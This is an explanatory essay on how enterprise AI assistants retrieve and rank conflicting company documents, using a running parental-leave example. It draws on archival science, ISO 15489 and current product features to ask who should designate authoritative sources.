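# Who Decides Which Internal Sources an Enterprise AI Treats as Authoritative

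## How a workplace AI answers from company documents, and what "authoritative" can mean

A workplace AI assistant, such as Microsoft 365 Copilot or ChatGPT's "company knowledge" feature, answers employees' questions from their company's own files, messages and databases. These assistants generally use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). For each question, the system searches a document store and gives the passages it finds to a language model, which writes the answer from them. The model usually wasn't trained on the company's documents, so its answer depends heavily on which passages it receives.

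Those passages often disagree. Staff revise a policy but leave the old version in its folder, or summarise it on a wiki page that they never update. Suppose an employee asks the assistant how long parental leave is. The figure is 20 weeks in the signed policy of March 2026, 16 on a wiki page from 2023, and "usually 24" in a manager's chat reply to a colleague. Anyone in the personnel office could tell the employee which figure counts and why, but most of the steps the assistant takes to reach an answer don't involve that judgment.

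### From the question to the answer

The assistant first needs access to the company's content, which it gets through connectors, programs that link it to other software. Microsoft has two kinds. Synced connectors copy outside content into Microsoft's own index, while federated connectors copy nothing and query the outside system when a user asks a question. The federated kind is newer; Bhatia (2026) presented it in *Federated Copilot connectors*, a May post on Microsoft's blog. Microsoft's *Federated connectors overview* lists Notion, which many companies use for their wikis, among the available sources.

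Indexes can lag behind the documents. According to Microsoft, Copilot's index adds new files from shared SharePoint sites, where the company stores its documents, once a day, but updates files already in the index immediately. So on the day the company signs its new leave policy, the assistant may find the 2023 wiki page but not the new policy.

Next the system splits documents into passages. For *EnterpriseRAG-Bench*, Sun, Rahmfeld and colleagues (2026) built a test collection of about 500,000 synthetic company documents and analysed it in segments of 512 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Splitting can separate a statement from the details that give it authority. The sentence about 20 weeks may be on page four of the policy, while the title, date and signature are on page one. Unless the system stores those details with each passage, the AI receives the sentence without them.

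The system then indexes the passages, usually in two ways. A keyword index records which words occur in which passages. A semantic index stores a vector for each passage, a long list of numbers that an embedding model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The system also computes a vector for each question and compares it with the passage vectors, most often by cosine similarity. This is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths, and it equals 1 when they point the same way. A search for "time off for new parents" can therefore find a passage about parental leave even if they have no words in common.

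Keyword search can outperform semantic (vector) search. Sun and colleagues put 500 questions to three systems, with the same model writing the answers. The system using keyword search answered 68.8% correctly, and the one using vector search answered 51.4%. An agent that browsed the folders with command-line tools, for up to ten minutes a question, reached 60.6%. Embedding models learn mostly from public text, and the researchers suspect that they handle internal code names and acronyms poorly.

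Neither method measures whether a passage is still in force. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, 2026) points out that when a company amends a policy from 30 days to 60, the old and new texts are almost equally similar to a question about it. Xu tested this on 60 synthetic policy topics, including parental leave, each with four successive versions. When a question asked for the current value, plain similarity search ranked a superseded version first 35% of the time. The test used a simple word-frequency measure and texts written from templates, so the exact figure shouldn't be applied to a commercial product. The mechanism is general, though, because "20 weeks" and "16 weeks" both closely match a question about weeks.

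Products adjust the order with other signals. Microsoft ranks content partly by what it knows about the user and the user's close network, which presumably includes the user's manager. OpenAI's *Work smarter with your company knowledge in ChatGPT* describes ranking sources "by recency and quality" but does not define quality. Volume also matters. The collection that Sun and colleagues modelled on a technology company holds 275,000 chat documents and 5,000 wiki pages and manuals, so each formal document is ranked against many informal ones. *W-RAG* (2026), a proposal for retrieval across several repositories, criticizes the usual design for assuming that one ranking function can compare evidence from very different stores.

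The model receives only the top-ranked records, and the cut-off can substantially affect its accuracy. *MMEnterprise-Bench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) simulates office projects in which people correct earlier figures while the old records stay in the store. On questions where sources conflict, the best of ten models, GPT-5.6 Sol, answered 36.3% correctly from ten retrieved records and 55.2% from fifty. Some of the failures at ten records must therefore have occurred because the record needed to resolve the conflict was not retrieved. But even with fifty records, the model got nearly half of these questions wrong.

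Finally, the model writes the answer and attaches citations, following standing instructions that the operator has placed before the question. *EvidenT* (2026), a paper on traceable enterprise assistants, prints the instructions from a pilot deployment. The model must answer only from the documents supplied, pick out "the most appropriate information", cite the documents' addresses, and reply that there is not sufficient information if the documents do not contain the answer. The instructions contain no rule for documents that disagree, so an assistant that answers "16 weeks" and links to the wiki page has followed them. The citation lets the employee check where the number came from, but the employee still has to know that the page is out of date.

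### Permission and authority

Vendors write at length about permissions, which control who may see a document. Microsoft states that Copilot can access only what the signed-in user is already allowed to open. With federated connectors, the outside system checks permissions using the user's own login. These controls protect against leaks, but they don't settle authority, which concerns which document prevails when an employee is allowed to read several, as with the three in the example.

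Access permissions can conflict with authority. Suppose the personnel office keeps the signed policy in a folder closed to ordinary staff, while the wiki is open to everyone. The permission system works as intended, but the employee gets the wiki's figure of 16 weeks. Whoever sets access rights therefore has some influence over the AI's answers, probably without thinking of it that way.

Vendors that address conflicting versions tend to leave the choice to the user or the model. Microsoft warns that Copilot can give outdated answers if someone points it at an old website or an earlier version of a file, and advises users to point it at the right one. That is sound advice for someone who knows which one is right, but the employee asking about leave doesn't. OpenAI's feature can run several searches to resolve conflicting details, and it can lay out the differing views when a team has not yet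 decided something. That seems right for an open question about next year's goals, but presenting three leave figures as three views would be a mistake, because the company has already made that decision.

It would help to designate sources, which means marking a document, site or repository as one the system should prefer or trust. People use "authoritative" in at least three senses, so it is useful to clarify what the mark would mean before asking who should apply it.

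### Three senses of the word

An authority can be someone with the power to issue a rule, or someone whom others recognise as knowing the subject. Philosophers call the first a practical authority and the second a theoretical authority. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) explains that a practical authority issues directives, which are reasons to act, while a theoretical authority, such as a doctor giving a diagnosis, gives people reasons to believe something.

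On a common account, practical authority is a normative power, meaning the ability to change people's rights and duties by following a specified procedure. Making a promise is an everyday example. Most theorists add that a legitimate authority's directives are binding whatever they contain, as long as the right body issues them in the right form. The leave policy fits this account closely. The employee is entitled to 20 weeks because the company adopted that number through its own procedure. Even if an economist showed that 22 weeks would have been wiser, the entitlement would still be 20.

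Joseph Raz, the philosopher whose version has been most influential, holds that such a directive gives a reason to act and a second-order reason not to act on certain competing reasons. How many competing reasons it displaces depends on the scope of the authority. The encyclopedia illustrates this with a workplace manager, whose authority may extend only to employees' duties at work. The manager in the leave example can presumably decide who covers the Friday shift. But if the company has given them no power over leave entitlements, "usually 24" changes nobody's entitlement, however senior they are or however firmly they say it.

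Some philosophers, including Hurd, have argued that practical authority is incoherent and that political authorities are really theoretical ones, experts on duties people already have. That view may work for the state, but it is hard to apply to company rules of this kind because, within any legal limits, there was no correct number of weeks for the company to discover before it chose one.

The standard source for the second sense is the librarian and philosopher Patrick Wilson, who in 1983 called it cognitive authority and described it as "influence on one's thoughts that one would consciously recognize as proper". White (2019), in *Patrick Wilson*, notes that Wilson chose the adjective to distinguish it from administrative authority, the power to compel behaviour. Wilson also distinguished it from expertise. The last person on earth could be an expert in survival but not an authority, because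 nobody else would be left to recognise the expertise. Blechinger (2023), in *Cognitive Authority, Expertise, and the Conspiracist Mindset*, quotes Wilson's book on the other features. Cognitive authority comes in degrees, holds only within some sphere, and rests on grounds such as occupation, training, reputation, past performance, or just the plausibility of what the person says.

Suppose a payroll clerk at the invented company has handled leave for fifteen years. Colleagues ask the clerk before they look anything up, and they are right to. The clerk has cognitive authority in Wilson's sense, but no power to change the 20 weeks. If the clerk's answer differs from the signed policy, the clerk either is mistaken or knows something about the policy that the employee does not, such as a later amendment.

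The third sense belongs to software. A document is "authoritative" when a ranking formula puts it first, or gives it a high score for its source. Such a score can stand in for either of the other senses, but it is neither of them, and the substitution is easy to miss. (When Yao, Zhang and Bi (2026), in *AuthorityBench*, cite Wilson and then measure a website's authority by its incoming links, they make the same substitution.) Xu's prototype shows how far a score can drift. It starts a policy document at a confidence of 0.90, a wiki page at 0.75 and a chat message at 0.30, which looks like common sense. It then halves each score every 30 days by default:

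confidence = starting score × 2^(−age in days / 30)

Leaving aside the prototype's adjustments for readership and user feedback, the policy in the example scores about 0.002 nine months after signing, which the formula raises to its minimum of 0.01. A week-old chat message scores about 0.26, and the policy drops below that in under two months. Xu treats these settings as defaults for operators to tune, and a company could choose a far longer half-life. But no half-life matches how a policy works, because a policy stays fully in force until someone replaces or withdraws it.

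### Rules and reports

The first two senses of authority apply to different kinds of document. A rule-making document, such as a leave policy, a price list or a delegation of signing powers, makes something true by being validly issued. A fact-reporting document describes something that is true or false independently of it. If an incident report puts an outage at 40 minutes and the server was down for 55, the report is wrong, even if the chief executive signs it and the board adopts it. The useful questions for reports are Wilson's: who wrote this, were they in a position to know, and what supports it? Wilson thought that truth carries no visible mark and that people have to make do with the best-attested opinion they can get.

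Two of the test collections above show what happens when designers leave this distinction implicit. In Xu's, the false documents are chat messages repeating recent rumours that contradict the official value. In a case Lee and colleagues describe, someone corrects an accuracy figure in chat and by email, and a revised data sheet follows, but the Notion page keeps the original, incorrect number. A fixed order of document types, with wikis above chat, would help with the first collection and do harm in the second. Part of the difference is that Xu's topics are largely rules (leave, expense limits, login timeouts), which a chat message ordinarily can't change, whereas the figure in Lee's case is a measurement, which anyone who spots the error can correct. Xu does concede that a message from a subject expert may be more reliable than a wiki page.

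Which document should prevail depends on the question as well as on the document. The manager's message doesn't set policy, but it may well be an accurate report of what people do. Perhaps people in that department usually take 24 weeks by adding annual leave at the end. If the employee had asked how long colleagues tend to be away, "usually 24" could be the best evidence in the document store, and the signed policy could be nearly irrelevant.

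Many documents also mix the two kinds. Suppose company rules let the duty officer classify outages. When that officer enters "Severity 1" in an incident report, the entry makes it a Severity 1 incident. The next line, on how long the outage lasted, is an ordinary claim that the logs may contradict. A policy can also open with statistics on last year's leave, and signing the policy doesn't make them accurate. Since RAG systems retrieve passages, marking a whole document as authoritative can give a sentence that only reports something the same authority as a rule.

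Even in the straightforward case, the March policy's authority depends on facts. The policy settles the length of leave if the company validly issued it and has not since replaced it. A signature alone cannot show whether the right person signed, whether this file is the text they signed, or whether a later version exists. That requires evidence about the record itself, which is the subject of the criteria in ISO 15489, the international standard for records management.

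## What makes a record authoritative in archival science and ISO 15489

ISO 15489-1 (International Organization for Standardization [ISO], 2016) defines a record as "information created, received and maintained as evidence and as an asset" by an organisation or person meeting legal obligations or doing business. A record can take any form, including a signed policy, a wiki page or a chat message.

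ISO explains "evidence", the important word in that definition, as documentation of a transaction. In ISO's terms, a record is authoritative when it is good evidence that a transaction took place. An employee asking about leave wants to know what the company owes them. The manager's chat message may be very poor evidence of that, even if it is excellent evidence that the manager told a colleague "usually 24".

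### The four properties

ISO gives authoritative records four properties: authenticity, reliability, integrity and useability. A record is authentic if someone can prove that it is what it purports to be and that the stated author created or sent it at the stated time. For the signed policy, the proof might be a signature and an entry in the board's minutes. For the chat message, the program's log of accounts and times is usually enough, unless someone else used the manager's account. The wiki page's authenticity depends on its title, because it could be authentic as "Staff notes on parental leave" but would purport to be something it isn't as "Parental Leave Policy", even if nobody forged it.

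A record is reliable if people can trust its contents as a full and accurate account and depend on them in later business. ISO advises that a record be made at the time of the event or soon after, either by someone with direct knowledge or by a system routinely used for the transaction. The leave policy doesn't quite fit this description because it sets a rule. It is evidence of the company's decision, so it is reliable if the text in the file is the text the company adopted. The wiki page may have been an accurate summary in 2023, but nobody can depend on it for a leave request today. The chat message is evidence of a habit, and its reliability depends on how many leave cases the manager has seen.

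A record has integrity if it is complete and unaltered. ISO 15489 allows some changes, but an organisation's policies should specify what people may add, when, and who may authorise it, and each authorised change should be visible and traceable. The company can meet this requirement for the policy by locking the file and attaching any amendments. The wiki's page history also makes changes traceable, but if any employee may change the number without approval, the history records those changes without preventing them. Many chat programs let senders edit or delete messages, and a single message is rarely complete, since its meaning depends on the question it answered.

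Useability means that people can locate, retrieve, present and interpret the record within a reasonable time. ISO adds that the record should stay connected to the process that produced it and to related records. The wiki page probably meets the first requirement best because it is open to everyone and written in plain language, but it may not link to the decision it summarises. The chat message is easy to open but hard to interpret. If the personnel office keeps the signed policy in a closed folder, the policy isn't useable for the employee who needs it, even if it is otherwise sound.

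A document can have all four properties and no longer be in force, so an assistant that relies on it can give the wrong answer. Suppose the company has also kept the signed leave policy that the March 2026 policy replaced. The old file is authentic, unaltered, easy to open, and reliable evidence of what the company decided at the time. In a similar case, ISO states that superseded records-management policies are records and that organisations should retain them. The company may well need the old leave policy, for instance if a former employee disputes leave taken in 2024. If the company wants its assistant to prefer the current policy, telling it to prefer records that are authoritative in the ISO sense is therefore not enough.

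### Why the standard relies on metadata

Readers can tell which of the two policies is in force only from the relationship between them. ISO places such facts in metadata, the data that describe a record's context, content and structure and how people have managed it. The metadata should cover the business setting in which the record was made, its relationships with other records, its identifiers, and a dated history of who did what to it. Some of this is fixed when the record enters the system, while the rest accumulates over time and documents the record's provenance.

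ISO treats metadata as part of the record. Without it, records "lack the characteristics of authoritative records". The text alone proves very little, since "20 weeks" reads the same in an adopted policy, a rejected draft and a forgery. Anyone who can edit an "approved by" field can change how much people trust the document, so ISO advises organisations to manage metadata as a record in its own right, with controlled access.

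### Duranti's account of reliability and authenticity

The idea that trust in a document depends on how people made and kept it is much older than ISO. Diplomatics is the study of how documents are created and how to prove them genuine. Duranti and MacNeil date its methods to the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries. They describe using these methods to work out what makes electronic records trustworthy.

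In *Concepts and principles for the management of electronic records* (1999), the archival scholar Luciana Duranti distinguishes reliability, the trustworthiness of a record's content, from authenticity, its trustworthiness as a record. Reliability depends on how complete the record's form is, including elements such as its date and signature, and on how closely the organisation controls the procedure for making it. A 2012 definition by Duranti and Corinne Rogers, quoted in the terminology database of the digital records research project InterPARES Trust, adds the author's competence.

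"Competence" has two meanings in these texts. Duranti and Rogers explain it as having the knowledge and skill to perform a task to a given standard. The 1999 article also uses it to mean assigned responsibility, which should determine whom a system allows to compile or annotate particular records. The payroll clerk has ample knowledge and skill but no assigned responsibility for leave policy.

Authenticity depends on what happens to a record after its creation. Duranti judges it by how the record was transmitted, whether the version is a draft, an original or a copy, and how its keepers have preserved it.

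A Canadian case shows why the procedure matters. In 1996 a commission investigating the deployment of Canadian forces to Somalia asked for the logs of a military operations centre, which contained all the messages headquarters received from forces abroad. The commission found blank entries and missing or duplicated serial numbers. Later investigations found no evidence of tampering but couldn't rule it out, because the centre had no standard procedures for the log, too few audits and ineffective security, and staff tended to bypass the awkward system. Duranti recounts that the commissioners concluded the logs were not a reliable record. Many company wikis would probably be judged unreliable for similar reasons.

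An authentic record can also be false. The incident report with the wrong outage time is authentic if the duty officer wrote it on the stated day and nobody has changed it since, and it will pass every check on its signature and edit history. A forged memo, on the other hand, could state the correct leave entitlement. Duranti's *Diplomatics*, a series of articles for archivists, places historical truth and juridical truth in "different logical categories", with neither ranking above the other.

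Even a reliable record can be wrong, because a competent officer who follows the procedure can still misread a clock. This may be why Duranti and Rogers list accuracy separately, calling records trustworthy if they are reliable, accurate and authentic. Reliability gives people good grounds for believing a record, which is about as much as Wilson thought anyone could have.

In 2008, Duranti and two colleagues wrote that reliability is the sole responsibility of whoever makes the record, in a passage that InterPARES Trust also quotes. If that is right, an administrator who marks the 2023 wiki page as trusted changes how the assistant treats the page but doesn't make its contents any more reliable. Duranti's *Reliability and Authenticity* had already warned in 1995 against emphasising reliability over authenticity or the reverse. A company with a strong security team can easily make this mistake,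 because backups and digital signatures protect false records as well as true ones.

### What splitting a document removes

Splitting a document into passages can remove much of what the archival criteria depend on. Duranti lists seven components of a record: medium, content, form, the action behind it, the persons involved, context, and archival bond (its link to the records before and after it). In a complete electronic record, these components are inseparably linked. A passage on its own keeps some of the content but may lose nearly everything else. Losing the archival bond is especially harmful here because the bond connects the March policy to the one it replaced and to any later amendment.

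Splitting also affects integrity. Suppose clause 4 of the policy grants 20 weeks and clause 9 limits this to employees with a year's service. A passage containing only clause 4 is accurate word for word but incomplete, and it will mislead a new employee who relies on it.

Even if a document keeps a date, it may be the wrong one. Duranti distinguishes the date an author gives a document from the dates it is sent, filed and retrieved. Suppose the personnel office moves its old policies to a new site in June 2026. If the index treats the date of the move as each document's date, a ranking formula that favours recent material will put the old policies above the policy signed in March.

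Changing a document's format can remove still more. According to Duranti, courts have rejected converting electronic records to other media because the converted versions lacked elements critical to their use as evidence. A printed spreadsheet, for example, doesn't contain the formulas behind its figures, and a program that extracts plain text for an AI index can drop them too. The Digital Preservation Coalition, a membership body for organisations that preserve digital material, advises capturing context and structure along with content when a record leaves its system, but notes that this is often difficult when the system has limited export functions.

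Splitting a policy into passages is still compatible with ISO 15489, which allows an organisation to keep content and metadata in different systems if it maintains the links between them. A passage stored with the policy's identifier, issuing body, effective date and status, plus a working link to the full text, remains traceable to an authoritative record. But the system has to give those details to the model as well as keep them in the index.

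### Drafts and chats

Many authentic records were never meant to state policy. Suppose that in February 2026 the personnel office circulated a draft that proposed 22 weeks. The draft is authentic and useful to anyone studying how the company reached its decision. But the word "draft" may appear only on the first page, so a passage from any later page can look like current policy.

The National Archives of Australia, in guidance updated in September 2026, tells government agencies that content AI tools generate for them is a Commonwealth record and carries the same obligations as any other. But agencies needn't keep all of it. Prompts, chat logs and minor drafts are generally of low value, and the final version that a person makes from them is usually the one to capture in a records system. One problem with keeping too much, according to the guidance, is that authoritative records become harder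 to find. RAG systems are particularly exposed to this problem because any draft that is kept can displace the final policy from the top-ranked passages.

The guidance also covers AI output that staff accept as a final record without checking it. The metadata for this output should identify it as AI-generated, and an unreviewed transcript's title or notes should also say that the content is unconfirmed. Without such a label, an error can be stored and later retrieved as a source. For example, an assistant wrongly answers "16 weeks", someone pastes the answer into meeting notes, and a later search retrieves the notes. Although the notes are an authentic record of the meeting, they now look like a second source for the wrong figure.

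The National Archives wants agencies to keep AI drafts that contributed significantly to important records or that show how someone reached a decision. A company will therefore hold some documents that an auditor needs but the assistant should normally ignore. Organisations use appraisal to evaluate which records to make and how long to keep them, but it doesn't settle which of those records the assistant should answer from.

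### What software can check

Software can enforce many of these criteria, most easily while people are making the record. Duranti recommends standard templates, access rights that follow each person's responsibilities, workflow rules that present a record only to the person competent to act on it, and an audit trail of every change. But audit trails help only while a record stays in the system where people made or received it. An AI index that holds copies needs to import the results of those checks along with the text.

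A common way to check integrity is with a hash, a short code computed from a file's contents that almost certainly changes if the contents do. The table sets out a rough division of labour. It includes whether a record is in force, which is not one of ISO's four properties, because the leave question depends on it.

| Property | What software can check | What needs human judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Authenticity | The sending account, the time and any digital signature | Whether the signatory had the power to issue the document |
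| Reliability | Whether the form is complete and the approval steps took place in order | Whether the author was in a position to know |
| Integrity | Whether the hash still matches and the log shows each edit | Whether an edit was proper, and whether anything was missing from the start |
| Useability | Whether the file opens, its links work and a search finds it | Whether readers will interpret it correctly |
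| Being in force | Whether a later document carries a "replaces" link to this one | Whether the later document validly replaces it, and for which employees |

The boundary between the last two columns can move. A language model can look up a signatory in the company's register of delegated powers, or compare the 40-minute outage with the server logs. But someone must first decide that this register is the valid one. If another model makes that decision, the same question arises about the documents it consults.

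### Software as an "agent", and the standards in preparation

The 2016 edition of ISO 15489 added a definition of an agent as an individual, workgroup or organisation responsible for, or involved in, creating, capturing or managing records. A note says software applications can count as agents "if they routinely perform records processes". The later vocabulary standard, ISO 30300, also requires that the software substitute for individuals or workgroups (ISO, 2020). Where the two standards' definitions conflict, the 2020 version takes precedence.

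An assistant that classifies and files meeting summaries, work that a records clerk used to do, appears to meet both conditions. The program that builds a RAG index meets them less clearly, because ISO includes indexing among the records processes but the program may not be replacing anyone. Whether software is an agent matters in practice because ISO says a record's metadata should identify the agents that acted on it. If software marked the wiki page as current, the page's history should show that. But the note doesn't give software authority to decide what counts. Involvement in a process is enough to make something an agent, and ISO separately states that the relevant business manager should authorise decisions about managing records.

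ISO has only begun to work out how its records standards apply to AI. *ISO/NP TS 25280-1*, a notice from the British standards body BSI, argues for a new series on the grounds that the existing standards cover all environments but give no guidance on implementing records processes and controls for AI. The working group had registered 49 experts from 17 countries and collected nine use cases, and in May 2025 its parent committee resolved to split the project into two parts.

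Part 1 covers ISO's principles for managing AI-generated records and other records associated with AI. Part 2, according to ISO, covers the use of AI to manage records. *ISO/AWI TS 25280-1*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, gives 31 March 2026 as Part 1's start date. ISO lists both parts at stage 20.00, which means they are registered projects but have not reached the committee-draft stage. A third part, on use cases, began on 4 August 2026, according to DIN's *ISO/AWI TR 25280-3*.

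## Who holds the power to designate sources

If a company wants its assistant to prefer certain sources, someone has to choose them. Archivists have argued for about a century over a similar question, who should select records for permanent preservation. Most of the people they proposed for that role have counterparts in a company today.

### The archivists' dispute over selection

*What is Past is Prologue*, by the Canadian archivist Terry Cook, describes the main positions on who should select records. Hilary Jenkinson, an archivist at the Public Record Office in London who published his major treatise in 1922, valued records as impartial by-products of an office's work. He thought archivists would spoil that impartiality if they picked out the records they considered important. He therefore wanted the office that created the records to do all the selecting and destroying, and archivists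 to look after the rest.

The main objection is that an office may select records that favour it. Cook argues that Jenkinson's approach would let a president such as Richard Nixon destroy records that reflected badly on him. Jenkinson had great faith in the British civil servants of his day, but even he worried that administrators might destroy too much or too little, or write records with history in mind. He offered no satisfactory remedy.

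Theodore Schellenberg, who worked at the US National Archives, gave archivists the job of deciding which records to keep. The Archives inherited about a million metres of federal records when it was created in 1934. By 1943 the backlog was growing by 600,000 metres a year, so someone had to throw most of it away. Schellenberg distinguished a record's primary value, its usefulness to the office that made it, from its secondary value to later researchers. Archivists would judge the secondary value, drawing on their training as historians and on advice from subject specialists. But researchers' interests change, and the American archivist Gerald Ham warned that an archivist who follows them becomes "a weathervane moved by the changing winds of historiography".

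Hans Booms, a German archivist, argued that only society, through freely formed public opinion, could make the selection of records legitimate. He was reacting against states that imposed their ideology on archives, and he wanted neither officials nor historians to set the standard. But society's values are hard to determine. Cook calls Booms's early proposal "amorphous", and by 1991 Booms preferred to study those values indirectly, through the functions of the institutions that serve society.

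Cook's own answer also starts from functions. Under a method that the National Archives of Canada adopted in 1991, archivists first work out which of an institution's functions, programmes and transactions matter most. They then read a selection of the records to test their conclusions. The method assumes that institutions and the citizens who deal with them indirectly represent society, which won't persuade anyone who distrusts the institutions. Ranking the functions also still takes the kind of personal judgement Jenkinson hoped to avoid.

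Mistakes in designating sources do less damage than mistakes in selecting records for an archive, provided someone notices them, because a company can withdraw a mark but nobody can bring back a destroyed record. Cook's order of work still applies well. For the leave question, it would mean asking first which office is responsible for setting leave, and then which of that office's documents is current.

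Under ISO 15489, the relevant business manager should authorise decisions about records, a rule closer to Jenkinson's position than to Schellenberg's. For the leave policy, that manager is presumably the head of the personnel office. The standard's requirement that changes be visible and traceable answers part of the objection to Jenkinson.

### Microsoft's authoritative sites

Microsoft gives administrators the power to designate sources. In a notice of 14 May, Microsoft (2026) announced a feature called Authoritative Sites, with general release to follow in June. When an administrator marks a SharePoint site as authoritative, Copilot gives its content priority in chat answers and search results. The feature has no effect until an administrator uses it, and it doesn't change who can open which files.

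According to Microsoft's documentation, a person who marks a site as authoritative must be a SharePoint Administrator or a Global Administrator (the most powerful role in a company's Microsoft 365 account) and must have a paid Copilot licence. A company can mark up to 100 sites. Microsoft says changes can take up to 72 hours to appear, though Office 365 for IT Pros' *SharePoint Online Gets Authoritative Sites* (2026) puts the wait at a few hours. If an administrator marks the wrong site, employees might get answers that favour it for up to 72 hours after the administrator removes the mark.

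At first, administrators could mark sites as authoritative only by typing commands or writing scripts. Microsoft (2025) planned to add menu controls to its admin centre in October 2025, then moved the date to September 2026, and on 17 July 2026 still listed them as in development. Topedia Blog's *Authoritative SharePoint sites can now be defined in the Microsoft 365 admin* (2026) reported on 1 November that administrators could define sites there and import or export the whole list. Only a Global Administrator can make changes in the admin centre, while a SharePoint Administrator still has to use PowerShell, Microsoft's command-line tool. Because the easier method requires the more powerful role, it is harder to hand the task to someone in the personnel or legal department.

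Administrators can apply the mark only to a whole site, not to a single folder or file. Asböck (2026), in *Authoritative Sites in SharePoint*, warns that everything on a marked site counts as trusted, even if someone adds false information. If the administrator marks the personnel office's site, the mark covers the March policy, but also the policy it replaced, the February draft proposing 22 weeks, and anything an intern uploads later. In effect, the administrator shares the power to designate with everyone who can edit the site. One reader of Office 365 for IT Pros commented that Microsoft would need to extend the mark to individual libraries and lists.

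Marking by site works best if a company's sites match its responsibilities. In an influential 1898 manual, Dutch archivists similarly assumed that an office's files would be arranged in the same way as the office itself. Cook thinks this no longer holds in modern organisations, where work crosses departmental lines and many offices keep records in several systems. For example, a company's leave rules might be on the personnel site, while the exceptions for one factory are on the factory's own site.

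Microsoft suggests marking the sites of departments such as HR, legal and communications as authoritative, trying the feature on a small group and adjusting the selection after feedback. *Authoritative Sites* (2026), an entry on Microsoft's product roadmap, gives company news, policies and updates as examples of suitable content. A news item may be out of date within a month, while a policy may last for years. Microsoft tells administrators to review the list regularly and remove outdated sites, but does not describe an expiry date or a way for employees to dispute a choice.

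According to Microsoft, administrators can also influence what employees find by promoting chosen resources with bookmarks, defining the company's acronyms, and keeping particular sites out of company-wide search and Copilot answers for most users. Another setting, Restricted SharePoint Search, limits search and Copilot mainly to an approved list of sites. It disappears on 31 January 2027, according to Mats Warnolf AB's *Copilot Search i SharePoint och OneDrive* (2026), the summary of a podcast episode by a Swedish consultant. Content hidden by the setting will then become searchable again, so some companies may soon have many more old documents competing with their current ones. The summary also describes choosing authoritative sites as an editorial decision, which seems right, but system administrators don't usually have editorial duties.

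Ordinary employees can also choose sources, on a smaller scale, when they build an agent, an assistant that answers from selected sites, folders or files. Microsoft's *SharePoint Is Becoming the Knowledge Platform for Copilot*, an October 2026 post by one of its employees, advises organisations to decide who owns each existing agent and whether its sources are authoritative. Otherwise, an agent called "Leave Helper" could answer from the 2023 wiki page just because its builder had that page open.

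### How other products assign the power

In Glean, an enterprise search product, verification is one person's statement that a document is accurate and up to date. Colleagues can hover over the verified document's green badge to see who verified it and when. The verifier can set a reminder to check the document again.

Slite's *Doc Verification* lets anyone who can edit a document verify it, as well as owners and administrators who can read it. Other people with read-only access can't verify the document, but they can flag it as outdated. Slite's AI agent then stops using it, and the document's owner gets a notice with the reader's message. A single reader can therefore stop the agent from using a document before anyone has checked the objection. This is unusually strong protection against old documents, but it could also exclude a valid one.

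In Dropbox Dash, another workplace search tool, only administrators can verify files. Dropbox's *How to verify files in search results* explains that an administrator attaches a file to chosen search phrases, and the file appears at the top when an employee enters one of those phrases exactly. An administrator could pin the signed policy to "parental leave", but an employee who typed "time off for new parents" wouldn't see it pinned unless the administrator had added that phrase too.

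Guru, a company knowledge base, lets both software and people verify content. Automatic verification is on by default, and Guru's *What is Verification?* recommends using it for most content when there is a lot of it. Groups of named people can also verify particular collections, and a separate permission lets people verify documents in outside systems such as Google Drive and SharePoint.

OpenAI's system chooses among documents by ranking them on recency and quality. Company administrators control which apps the system can search and which employees can use them. They could disconnect a chat program, but OpenAI's launch announcement describes no way to rank a signed policy above a wiki page.

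| Product | Who designates | What they mark | Expiry | How others can object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | SharePoint or Global Administrators | Whole sites, up to 100 | None described | None described |
| Glean | Users | Single documents | Optional reminder to verify again | Request verification and give a reason |
| Slite | People who can edit the document; owners and administrators who can read it | Single documents | Date set by the verifier | Request verification or flag as outdated |
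| Dropbox Dash | Administrators | Single files, for chosen phrases | None described | None described |
| Guru | Named verifiers, collection owners and authors; software | Single cards and outside documents | Date, or "does not expire" | Flag as inaccurate |
| OpenAI company knowledge | The vendor's ranking system | No mark; administrators choose apps | Does not apply | None described |

Expiry dates help with forgotten documents, but they aren't tied to the events that make a document outdated. Suppose the wiki page's author verified it in February 2026, when 16 weeks was still correct, and set the verification to expire after three months. The company signed the new policy in March, but the page would keep its badge until May unless someone flagged it. Ideally, adopting a new policy would remove the badge from documents that state the old one.

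### Who is best placed to decide

IT administrators have a wide view of the company's sites and usually gain nothing from a leave entitlement of 16 weeks rather than 20, so they are fairly neutral. But they lack competence in both senses archivists use. They may not know the leave rules, and the company hasn't made them responsible for those rules. Employees also can't easily hold them to account, because the label on a result from a marked site, "From your organization", doesn't show who chose the site or why.

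The personnel office knows which leave policy is in force because it handled the adoption, and it is likely to hear about amendments first. If the company has also given it the job of issuing leave rules, its claim to decide rests on that assignment as well as its expertise. Jenkinson's trust in the creating office seems reasonable here, at least if the office designates the full text the company adopted rather than a convenient summary.

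Trusting a team to decide which of its sources are authoritative is harder to justify for documents that report facts. For example, an operations team might write an incident report that understates the length of an outage. If managers judge the team by its outages, the team has a reason to want its report to outrank the server logs. Its members may therefore be the wrong people to choose between the two sources, even if they are the best informed in the company.

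Local ownership also requires each source to have an owner. *SharePoint Is Becoming the Knowledge Platform for Copilot* lists unclear ownership, along with outdated policies and duplicate documents, among the causes of "polished but unreliable answers". A wiki page may have nobody to verify it after its author changes jobs.

Records managers know a great deal about document versions, though they may know little about a subject such as parental leave. Their work involves checking who issued a document, what it replaced and whether the file contains the adopted text. They also seldom have a stake in the contents. Yet none of the six products is described as having a role specifically for them. A company can make a records manager a verifier in Guru, but in Microsoft 365 that person needs administrator rights or an administrator willing to help.

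A small records team would also struggle to check everything. At five minutes each, checking the 5,000 wiki pages and manuals in Sun and colleagues' test collection once would take 417 hours. Repeating the check every three months, the example period Slite gives, would take about 1,670 hours a year, close to a full-time job. If 500 document owners divided the work equally, each would spend 50 minutes a quarter. Records managers could do more good by focusing on the far fewer documents that set rules.

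Employees who rely on the answers find mistakes that nobody else would. Someone who plans for the 16 weeks of leave listed on the wiki, then learns from the personnel office that they have 20, has found an error in the wiki. Employees also test the AI on the questions people actually ask, which no administrator could fully predict. But they are less suited to choosing which document should prevail. It isn't clear how to turn many views into one decision, a problem that Booms's appeal to public opinion shares, and a prospective parent has an obvious reason to prefer the manager's "usually 24". It makes sense to let every employee object and to leave the decision to someone with assigned responsibility.

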